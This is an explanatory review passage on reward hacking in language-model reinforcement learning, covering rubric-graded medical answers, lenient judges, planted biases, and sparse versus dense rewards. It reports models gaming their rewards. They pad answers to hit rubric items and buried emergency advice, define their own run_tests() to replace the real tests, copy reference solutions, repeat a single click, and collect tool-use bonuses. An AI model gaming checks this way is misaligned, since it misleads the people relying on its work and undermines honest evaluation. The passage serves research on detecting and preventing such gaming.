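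The claim fails in simple cases. Two policies that always answer correctly are equally good under the verifier, but the new reward favours the one with the higher thinking score. It can also favour a less accurate policy. A policy that is right 80 percent of the time with a thinking score of 1 earns 0.80 on average, while one that is right 90 percent of the time with a score of 0.2 earns 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.76. The new reward does provide a narrower guarantee that the highest-scoring response is correct on any question the model can answer correctly.

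Group normalisation also gives the bonus more influence than its weight of 0.2 suggests. If four responses to an easy question are all correct and earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With the verifier alone, all four advantages would be zero, so the thinking score determines the whole update on such questions. Its small differences then count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does on other questions. Rewarding how reasoning looks can also make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

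Across three models, adding the thinking score raised average accuracy on science and mathematics tests by about 2 to 4 points over training with the verifier alone. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models reasoned better, but DeepSeek-V3.2 judged that comparison as well, so a model that had only learned this judge's preferences would have won it too.

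## How do models exploit rubrics with many criteria?

People often ask language models for things that no program can check, such as medical advice or an overview of a research field. Developers can train on such requests with a rubric reward, in which a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria. Unlike with a single score from a reward model, they can then see which criteria a response missed. Developers of production models including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 report using rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though they often give few details (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

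### From a question to a score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, includes a typical rubric. A patient who has been in a car accident has neck and abdominal pain and asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria, including these four:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 |
| Avoids giving a single certain diagnosis | 9 |
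| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries | 7 |

A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum of 233. Listing the warning signs therefore adds about 4 percentage points, and repeating the patient's own statement about the accident adds about 3. When responses to the same question score similarly, a few such easy points can determine which ones training reinforces.

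A response can earn points it doesn't deserve in three ways. The judge may give credit by mistake, the criteria may omit or misstate something important, or points from easy criteria may make up for missing a crucial one when the scores are added.

### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of judge errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, with one run for each subject using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the same responses on the same criteria, so any difference in score had to come from the judging. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed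 on 92 percent of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

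The rising share of mistaken credits does not by itself prove that the model was learning to fool the judge, because once a model stops improving and earns few new genuine credits, the share rises even if the number of mistaken ones does not. But quality also fell on an outside measure, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 percent while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6 percent. The researchers did only one run of each kind, but larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in mistaken credits under the weaker judge.

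GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for part of a requirement, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related but different claim, in roughly equal proportions.

#### Planting a known bias

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. A second copy of the judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a particular feature: a set of favoured words, a blessing, praise of the response itself or a fixed format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one, and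 recorded the ordinary rubric score separately to measure quality.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. Within each dataset, the more a feature was already associated with good answers, the sooner the model began exploiting it. Blessings were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model began exploiting it at step 460. This may be because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies. However, each dataset had only three cases to compare.

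Rewarding self-praise lowered the model's score the most. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. When the bonus went to favoured words or blessings instead, the model scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, slightly better than before training but without most of the improvement. The bonus was large, since Wang, Hao and colleagues counted a rubric score of just over 0.5 as a success, so these figures don't show how much harm the biases of ordinary judges do.

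They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of gaming. It sees the responses and the combined reward, but not the separate rubric score. It compares early and late responses to find a suspected trick, then narrows down when the trick took hold. It detected all six cases, and its estimates of when gaming started were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined samples at fixed intervals missed three. All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

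#### Dropping random criteria

Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized". A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every question, whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) aims to make such habits less reliable by randomly omitting some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

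Suppose one response leads its rivals by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first response's lead is always either 10 or 0, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. Dropout therefore makes the reward for relying on one criterion noisier, which may slow the learning of a trick. It may also slow the learning of decisive advice that only one criterion checks. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

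They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it climbed to 72 percent. For the same model, averages over steps 400 to 600 were:

| Criteria left out | Medical, Claude's score | Science, Claude's score | Science, GPT-4o-mini's excess over Claude |
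|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout reduced the gaming but did not stop it. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain less from dropout. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge such as Claude, which cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

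Leaving out similar criteria together helped further. If two criteria are near-duplicates and each is independently left out half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Leaving them out together raises that to half.

### Criteria that leave something out

A better judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues examined this in the medical model they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They had the three frontier models compare its responses with the untrained model's. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without one.

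When scoring without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. The average response had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

The rubrics gave the model little reason to avoid this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model met more of the criteria that rewarded inclusion but slightly fewer of those that required avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since they did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

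Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such gaps before training starts. Their simplest example is a question about the capital of France. A rubric that checks only for "Paris" gives full marks to a response that also places the city in Asia. To find and repair gaps of this kind, their program repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
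2. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The program keeps the revision if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The repair process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Accuracy in identifying the better response was 70.1 percent with the original rubrics, 77.1 percent with the repaired ones, and 74.0 percent with the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad responses, accuracy reached only 71.7 percent.

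Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6 percent before training to 18.2 percent with the original rubrics and 24.3 percent with the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the repaired rubrics beat the originals by less than a percentage point on the same measure. The researchers regard these results as indirect evidence of less gaming, since a better rubric can also improve a model in other ways.

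### Making up for missing advice

Even with a careful judge and sensible criteria, a weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious omission by meeting other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how much this matters in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 300 steps, using the small model Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the results on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* uses detailed criteria for each question, much like the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

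Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its average response grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In one emergency, the model wrote 2,165 characters before telling the patient to call 911. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was to avoid obscuring the referral with too much text.

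DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect substitute for a physician, although it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared responses without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66 percent of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94 percent.

#### A sum and a joint requirement

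Suppose a patient has symptoms of a heart attack and the rubric has six criteria. The first three concern the emergency and the last three give background:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 4 | Yes | No |
| Do not drive | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Do not stay alone | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Likely causes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Hospital tests | 2 | No | Yes |
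| Diet and exercise | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Score as a sum** | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| **Score with joint requirements** | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

When the points are summed, the long answer scores higher even though it never tells the patient to call an ambulance. If the three emergency criteria are joint requirements, a response gets the group's 8 points only by meeting all three, so the short answer scores higher.

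An answer that met all six criteria would score 1 under either rule, so the long answer doesn't get the highest possible score even under the sum. The problem arises because a model in training can't yet meet every criterion reliably and tends to improve first where points are easiest to earn. Suppose it recommends an ambulance in 20 percent of its answers and gives each of the other two pieces of emergency advice in 90 percent, all independently. Under the sum, recommending the ambulance ten percentage points more often raises the average score by 0.029, twice as much as the same increase for "do not drive". Under the joint requirement, it raises the average by 0.046, which is 4.5 times as much as the same increase for "do not drive". The joint requirement therefore rewards the model more for improving the weakest part of its emergency advice.

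Before training, the researchers tested the scoring incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. When the score was the sum of the criteria, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria into joint requirements removed the reward for this padding. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8, perhaps because many groups already failed for another reason.

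#### What restored appropriateness

The researchers then trained the smaller model on several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
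| Same criteria, joint requirements | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the responses by 42 percent recovered almost none, although they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, although changing weights is a common remedy in control tasks. Yang, Guo and colleagues got a similar result with a method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ. Models trained with it scored 27.0 percent on their medical benchmark, compared with 28.2 percent for ordinary training.

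ProRubric, the researchers' method, has a language model rewrite each rubric as two to five broader requirements. Each requirement describes what a good answer must achieve and what would make an answer fail. For the car accident, 32 criteria became four requirements, and a response fails the one on recognizing an emergency if it presents the situation as non-urgent. With this rubric format, the model's reply about the feverish baby was half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria.

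A strict joint requirement was not essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each requirement reached 36.3, and asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. In these versions, the judge no longer gives separate credit for each small criterion. A judge that gives an overall score may also apply standards that the rubric doesn't state, such as relevance, so part of its benefit could come from filling gaps in the criteria.

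Another result suggests that gaps in the rubric did contribute. The researchers added one heavily weighted criterion to the ordinary sum, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. They don't count this as part of their method because the criterion nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. But the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics omit important faults, and the two explanations are compatible.

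Lenient judging probably contributed too. A judge from the same family as Doubao-mini credited the trained model on about 45 percent of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from 28 percent for the untrained model. Joint requirements could make such errors more common, since giving full credit for a partly met requirement was one of the judges' most frequent mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

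None of the rubric rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its two to five requirements, so a response can gain by covering more of them, much as a solution can gain from extra steps when a program sums step scores. A model trained to imitate example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the highest-scoring of six candidates under the rubric, so the rubrics were useful for choosing answers even though training directly on their scores lowered appropriateness. But the imitating model lost almost 6 points on a medical exam.

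The results also varied by subject. Using a common set of criteria for all subjects, the researchers found that training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a research topic, because the task required a long list of relevant points.

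### Is the number of criteria to blame?

No study here changed the number of criteria while keeping their content and the way they were combined the same. The closest is a version of ProRubric that merged the whole rubric, originally around thirty separately rewarded criteria, into a single requirement. It reached an appropriateness of 36.9, compared with 36.8 for two to five requirements and 26.0 for the original sum of separate criteria. The content was broadly the same in all three.

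This partly supports the argument by Yang, Jiang and colleagues that every added component gives a model something else to exploit. The harm came from rewarding many small items separately, not from asking for many things. However, when the items were reduced to one, all the responses in a group received the same reward about two thirds of the time. The model learned nothing from those groups, and coverage fell to 33.5.

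Comparing subjects also gives little reason to blame the number of criteria alone. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others about 30, yet appropriateness fell more in science than in dialogue and rose in writing. The subjects differ in too many other ways for this to settle the question. In *Rubric Armor*, the repairs made rubrics more accurate while the average number of criteria on one benchmark barely changed, from 4.36 to 4.66, so the content of the criteria mattered.

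Yang, Guo and colleagues varied how many criteria counted at each training step. On medical questions, leaving out 20 to 50 percent of the criteria worked at least as well as using them all, while leaving out 60 percent worked slightly worse. They had expected that using too few criteria would miss important aspects of quality. Every criterion still counted at some point in training, so permanently cutting a rubric to half its length might give quite different results.

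## What happens when the two kinds of reward are compared directly?

In a direct comparison, researchers train the same model on the same task and change only the reward. Few have done this mainly to study gaming. More often, a paper about a new system includes a short test of an alternative reward and reports how well the system performed, but not how often it gamed the reward. The results conflict, largely because the denser reward measures something different in each comparison.

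### Partial credit for similar text

Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models to operate office software through a web browser. At each step, the model reads the code of a web page, reasons about it and writes an action, such as a click on a particular button. The reward they call sparse compares this action with the one in a known solution and adds up three terms:

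- 1 for the right action on the right element, or 0.1 if only the type of action is right
- 0.1 for the correct format
- −0.9 for any text after the tag that ends the action

A correct action therefore earns 1.1, and a click on the wrong button earns 0.2. Zhuang and colleagues compared this reward with two denser ones. The first gave partial credit based on how closely the action's text matched the correct text. The second gave all-or-nothing credit for the type of action and partial credit for similarity only on the details, such as which button to click.

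Under the first dense reward, the average reward quickly reached nearly 0.6 and then fluctuated, while the responses shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat the most common action in its prompts, click('a324'), whatever the page contained. Under the second dense reward, it endlessly added actions after the end tag. Training on the sparse reward was stable and gave the best results, but that reward also penalized text after the end tag. If the second dense reward lacked that penalty, its failure is weak evidence about the effect of partial credit.

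The first failure is easier to interpret. Suppose similarity is the share of matching characters and the correct action is click('a517'). The most common click matches it in 10 of 13 characters and earns 0.77, although it presses the wrong button. An exact match earns 1, so the best policy under this reward is still to act correctly. Unlike the bicycle that rode in circles and collected reward on every lap, the web agent settled on an action that earned less than the correct one. Repeating one click is easier to learn than reading a page, and once every response in a group contains the same click, training has no signal for improvement.

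Text similarity is a better guide in other tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses it for a task in which the model has to produce a particular sequence, so each correction brings the model closer to success, whereas the label "a324" is no closer to "a325" than to any other button. The study's sparse reward also had a loophole. The model earned it for any response that contained the target sequence, so the researchers added a length penalty to stop the model from rambling until the sequence appeared.

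Two other studies gave partial credit for incomplete answers and got opposite results. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a system to answer questions from a database, with one part selecting the relevant columns and another writing the query. Rewarding only an exactly correct set of columns improved the selection by 2.7 points. A graded reward for finding needed columns and avoiding others improved it by 0.8 points, and left the whole system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the graded reward favoured plausible but incomplete sets, which it calls reward hacking. It also suggests that this reward produced larger and more frequent updates that outweighed those training the query writer, which would be a different problem from reward hacking.

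In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models had to put the parts of a document back in order. Partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward worked about equally well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the all-or-nothing reward made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model much worse. The paper attributes this to successes being too rare for stable training. A query usually fails if one necessary column is missing, whereas a partly correct order shows that the model understood some of the document.

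### Partial credit from the same tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes the comparison that measures gaming most directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests, and the model can pass without solving the problem.

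Both rewards gave 0.5 for code that compiles. The sparse one added 3 if the program passed every test, and the dense one added 3 times the share of tests passed. The researchers counted a response as gaming if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. They ran each experiment ten times.

Gaming spread slightly later under the dense reward than under the sparse one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The delay came after the model first exploited the loophole, which happened no later under the dense reward. Gaming eventually reached about the same level under both rewards, and the dense reward improved programming performance only slightly.

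The researchers explain the delay by the first 50 hacks, which had a lower average advantage under the dense reward. Suppose a group has 16 responses that all compile. One is a hack, and the other 15 are honest attempts that fail, of which five pass no tests, five pass 40 percent and five pass 80 percent:

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the hack | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average reward in the group | 0.69 | 1.81 |
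| Standard deviation | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Advantage of the hack | 3.87 | 1.62 |

The hack earns the same score with either kind of reward, but partial credit raises the average and spreads out the other scores, so the hack stands out less. It still has the highest score in the group, and training continues to reinforce it.

*Kevin* (2025) gives a similar explanation for gaming in models that write code for graphics processors. A small model often copied the reference solution instead of writing its own. When it couldn't produce a correct program, the copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, and the advantage calculation reinforced them disproportionately. Switching to a stronger model helped, but that model also found a shortcut by optimizing only the simple operations and leaving the important ones unchanged. The researchers then introduced a stricter check that gave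 no reward to any program that used the library's ready-made operations.

Partial credit caused a different problem in two of the coding runs, where responses suddenly grew until all of them reached the length limit. One of these runs had no loophole, so the growth was not a way of cheating the tests. The researchers think partial credit sometimes ranked a rambling response above an ordinary failed attempt, which made rambling more common.

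### An exact check of every step

The dense reward in the coding study contained no information that could expose a hack. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) added such information in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that record how each quantity depends on the others, so a program could check every step of a solution against the graph, including the quantities it used and the number it reached.

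They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on problems of 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of 11 to 14. The reward combined a verdict on the final answer with the share of steps that were correct:

R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv

R_out is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R_pv is the score for the steps, and α sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues tried several mixtures and found the best balance with α = 0.2, which gives the steps four times the weight of the answer. They also tried a strict version that rewards a correct answer only if every step is correct. For a problem with 12 steps, the rewards work out as follows:

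| Solution | Answer only | α = 0.2 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, half the steps wrong | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 11 steps correct | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

With the mixture, a lucky shortcut earns less than an honest attempt that fails at the end.

Checking the steps raised the share of harder problems (15 to 20 operations) solved at the first attempt by 4 to 5 percent. The strict reward also brought substantial gains, and the models made fewer structural errors in their reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if both the steps and the answer were correct, so some of the gain may have come from replacing shortcuts with proper solutions rather than from reaching more correct answers.

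The strict version gives one all-or-nothing verdict per solution, so it is as sparse as the answer-only reward. Its success suggests that the benefit came from what the reward checked and did not require more frequent feedback. But few real tasks come with a graph of the correct steps, and the trained process reward models that usually take its place make mistakes.

### A judge's score for every turn

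Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a process reward of that fallible kind. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers using software tools. The tasks were selecting shots, ordering them, cutting them to length and adding sound and transitions. One version of the training used only a score for the finished result. The others added a score for every turn, averaged over three verdicts from a language model. The advantage of a turn was:

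advantage for the result + λ × advantage for the turn

The weight λ was 0.5. In one run it stayed there, and in another it fell to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates. On tasks from films that the model had not seen in training, the results were:

| Reward | Overall score | Sound and transitions | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
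| Result only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Result and turns, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Result and turns, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the model kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of budget. The judge's scores continued to rise while the scores for the results fell. Suppose an attempt never finishes and its result has an advantage of −0.6. If the judge rates one tool call well above the average for that turn, giving it an advantage of 1.6, the total is −0.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2. Training then encourages a tool call that contributed to the failure.

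The same judge was useful early in training, especially on the sound and transitions task, which was by far the longest. It rated 17 percent of the untrained model's turns on that task as good and 36 percent as bad, and a single score for the result doesn't distinguish the good turns from the bad ones. On the three shorter tasks, the temporary process reward made almost no difference. The average score was 0.568 with it and 0.559 with the result reward alone.

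Zhao and colleagues evaluated each trained model four times, which reduces noise in the evaluation but doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Even so, the difference in the share of attempts cut off, 0.3 versus 44.1 percent, is very large.

### Robots and a diffractometer

Most comparisons outside language models measure speed and success, and gaming only indirectly. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to rotate a crystal until an axis of symmetry lines up with an X-ray beam. It sees only the pattern of spots that the crystal produces. Both rewards gave 100 for getting within five degrees of the target. The sparse one also subtracted 1 at every step, while the dense one added a reward for progress:

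100 × (previous distance − new distance) / (starting distance × √t)

Distance here is the angle to the target, and t is the step number. Over five training runs with each reward, the system learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end.

The dense reward has a small loophole. Dividing by √t means a step towards the target earns more than the same step back loses afterwards. Suppose the target is 50 degrees away and the system turns the crystal by 10 degrees per step. The first step forward earns 20, and stepping back loses about 14. Without discounting, alternating between the two forever would earn about 12 in total, because later steps count for less. Going straight to the target earns about 165, so the system has no reason to use the loophole.

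Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found that a sparse reward could produce better behaviour in the end. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a target. They trained it 30 times with each of three rewards:

- minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it
- 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere
- −1 per step until the fingertip stops inside the target, which ends the episode

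The arm learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with −1 per step. But once trained, the policies given −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast as the distance-reward policies on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also earned more of the distance reward than the policies trained on it. The distance-reward policies had therefore learned a worse solution rather than gamed their reward, since behaving as intended would have earned them more of it.

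The third reward in this experiment also came with different rules, since it alone ended the episode at the target and required the arm to stop there. The first two both used episodes of 1,000 steps, so comparing them is fairer, and the difference between them was smaller. Vasan and colleagues also trained four real robots with a reward of −1 per step, which took two to three hours each. They recommend this reward only if the untrained robot reaches the goal by chance at least about ten times in 20,000 steps.

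*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) varies the reward and the presence of an opponent separately. The researchers trained racing drones with either a dense reward for progress towards the next gate or a sparse one for passing gates and winning, and trained them either alone or against an opponent. The sparse reward on its own did not often beat the dense one, but the sparse reward with an opponent did best. If both had changed at once, the effect of competition could have been mistaken for an effect of the sparse reward.

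The advantage was clearest on tracks with obstacles, where a drone had to fly away from a gate before reaching it. Under the progress reward, a detour has almost no effect on the total, because the drone regains what it lost once it flies back toward the gate. But the loss comes first, so a drone in training may turn back before it discovers the way round. Pasumarti and colleagues also blame the dense reward for restricting exploration. Their sparse reward still had four terms, including penalties for crashing and for abrupt commands, so the experiment does not compare a complicated reward with a simple one.

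Robotics researchers also combine the two kinds of reward. In a simulated sorting task, *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (2024) found that a dense reward for following waypoints did worst, a sparse reward for success did better, and the two together did best. *DenseReward* (2026) added a learned progress score to a sparse reward for robot arms. The score was scaled to keep the total progress reward comparable to the reward for success, and the combination matched or beat the sparse reward alone.

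### The same terms, combined differently

The same reward terms can have different effects depending on how they are combined. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model that looks up information before judging long answers. The model earned a reward for a correct judgement, plus a bonus if it had also chosen the right tools. Without the bonus, the model stopped using tools and judged less accurately. Doubling the bonus's weight made no significant difference. But when the model could earn the bonus despite a wrong judgement, it learned to collect rewards for tool use alone, which the researchers call reward hacking.

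*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training on the answer score alone collapsed, and the model called tools excessively even though no term rewarded tool calls. Simply adding the auxiliary terms to the answer score prevented the collapse, but the model performed worse than when those terms counted only for correct answers. Among the versions with auxiliary terms, the one that applied this condition at a fixed strength performed worst, so making the terms depend on correctness doesn't guarantee a good result.

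### Why the results differ

The three main comparisons with language models test different aspects of gaming. In the web task, the denser reward created a new way to score well without doing the job, because similar text can describe the wrong action. In the coding task, the loophole gave full marks under both rewards, so the experiment could measure only how quickly a model learns to exploit it. In the arithmetic task, the added check closed a loophole in the answer-only reward.

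| Comparison | What the denser reward measured | What else may have affected the result | Evidence about gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Similarity of text | Penalty for extra text | Shrinking responses, repeated actions |
| Coding | Share of the same tests passed | Spread of scores in each group | Count of programs that replaced the tests |
| Arithmetic | Correctness of each step | Evaluation used the same check as training | Errors in the steps |
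| Trailer editing | A model's opinion of each turn | Only one training run reported per reward | Falling results as the judge's scores rose |
| Diffractometer | Change in distance | Size of the rewards | Success rate only |
| Robot arm | Distance | Rules for ending an episode | Policies compared on the distance reward they earned |

These results don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that sparse rewards are harder to hack, at least as a general rule. The web and editing results fit the claim, but the coding result shows little difference and the arithmetic result contradicts it. The accuracy of the added signal explains the pattern better. Adding an exact check reduced gaming, adding a loose similarity score increased it, and adding partial credit from the same tests changed it little. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in their models, tasks and measures of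 gaming.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

A decisive experiment would separately vary the frequency of feedback, the number of reward terms and the accuracy of the reward. In a programming task, for example, the reward could arrive after each function or only after the whole program. It could be one score or a weighted sum of five scores, each from a fifth of the same tests. The tests could be thorough or have known gaps. Training a model on each of the eight combinations would show the effect of each property, and whether frequent feedback does more harm when the tests are weak. The experiment would also have to keep partial credit the same throughout or vary it as a fourth property.

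Researchers would need hidden tests, not used in training, so that they could measure gaming the same way for every reward. They should compare models at the same level of real success as well as after the same number of training steps, because otherwise a reward that teaches a model nothing will look safe.

Direct comparisons would also need many training runs, because a few can mislead, as studies of models that learn where to click on a screen show. *GuirlVG* (2025) compared several rewards and found that a graded score for overlap with the target gave 81.6 percent accuracy, while an all-or-nothing version of the same measure gave 79.9 percent. The best reward checked whether the click landed inside the target. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), however, found that denser rewards did about as well as that check. When *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) repeated a comparison of two rewards with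 three random seeds, effects of up to 1.42 points changed direction from one seed to another, and the 1.7-point gap in *GuirlVG* is only slightly larger.

Ten runs per reward, as in the coding study, can detect only large effects. Even if gaming took over in all ten runs with one reward and in six with the other, the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Having an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in gaming from 60 to 40 percent of runs takes about 97 runs per reward. Every run in the proposed experiment would provide evidence about all three properties, so about 25 runs for each of the eight combinations would be enough to detect an average effect of that size for each property. That is 200 runs in total, fewer than a third of the 670 carried out for the coding study's whole paper.
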